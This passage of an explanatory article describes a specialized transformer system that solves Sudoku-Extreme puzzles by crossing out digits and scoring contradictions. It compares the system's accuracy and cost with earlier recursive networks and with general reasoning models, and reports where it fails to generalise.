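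1. The network reads the record. It gives each remaining digit a confidence score and estimates whether the record already contains a contradiction.
2. Software crosses out every digit with a score below 10%.
3. If a cell has no digits left, or the contradiction score exceeds 60%, the attempt starts again from the original puzzle.
4. If some cells are still undecided, the software picks one at random and enters the network's preferred digit as a guess.

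The system runs 64 attempts at each puzzle in parallel, for up to 1,000 rounds. Training penalizes wrongly crossing out a digit eight times as heavily as wrongly keeping one, because an attempt can't recover a crossed-out digit.

Davis and colleagues trained three copies on 1,000 puzzles and rearranged versions of them. Training took 13 minutes per copy on one Nvidia B200 chip. The copies solved an average of 99.988% of the 422,786 test puzzles. They gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million evaluations and left the other unsolved puzzles unanswered. Two earlier recursive networks, HRM and TRM, solved 55.4% and 79.5% of a sample of these puzzles and gave wrong answers to the rest. Both networks pass hidden vectors from one round to the next instead of an explicit record.

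The contradiction score lets the system leave a puzzle unanswered. Without it, the system returned wrong grids for 300 of 409 puzzles. Passing hidden vectors along with the record didn't help, and in one version it lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. The network performed almost perfectly in tests, but unlike a conventional solver, whose deductions are correct by design, it isn't guaranteed to cross out only wrong digits.

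### General models on the same puzzles

In April 2026, Davis and colleagues also gave 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles to each of three general models that reason in writing: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4. None solved any. In October, they tested three newer models on 50 puzzles at a high effort setting, with at most 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle.

| Model | Solved | Average output tokens | Average cost per puzzle | Attempts cut off |
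|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 | 6 (provider errors) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 | 14 (token limit) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 | 11 (provider errors) |

With 50 puzzles, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 40% to 67%. Attempts cut off by the token limit count as failures, so a higher limit might raise its score. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of the 44 puzzles it finished. The researchers do not report token limits for the April tests, so different settings may account for part of the improvement. But zero out of 200 for three models is too low for chance to explain the change.

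The specialized system solves almost all of the puzzles and needs about 0.04 seconds of chip time for each. Since it is a transformer, its success can't show that transformers are unsuited to this kind of deduction. It differs from the general models in its training, looped layers, explicit record and the search around it.

Training on the puzzles is not enough. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, an ordinary language model with about 1,000 times as many weights, to write out the 81 digits of the solution without reasoning first. It solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 tries at each. It did solve 98.6% of easy puzzles with one empty cell and 55.9% of easy puzzles with 16, so it had learned the format and some of the rules.

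The lattice design changes the model and also handles a much narrower task. It needs new training for each kind of puzzle, whereas the general models work from a description in the prompt. The three October models, without any special training, solved 96% to 100% of 50 Snowflake Sudoku puzzles, which use six-cell hexagons joined in irregular shapes.

The specialized system also solved every snowflake puzzle of the sizes it had trained on. But when it had trained on shapes with four to six hexagons and was tested on shapes with seven to ten, it solved only 77% and gave wrong answers to 16%. On ARC-AGI, a family of tests in which a solver must work out each puzzle's rules from a few examples, a simple adaptation scored about 36%. More searching didn't help there, because the contradiction score had become unreliable.
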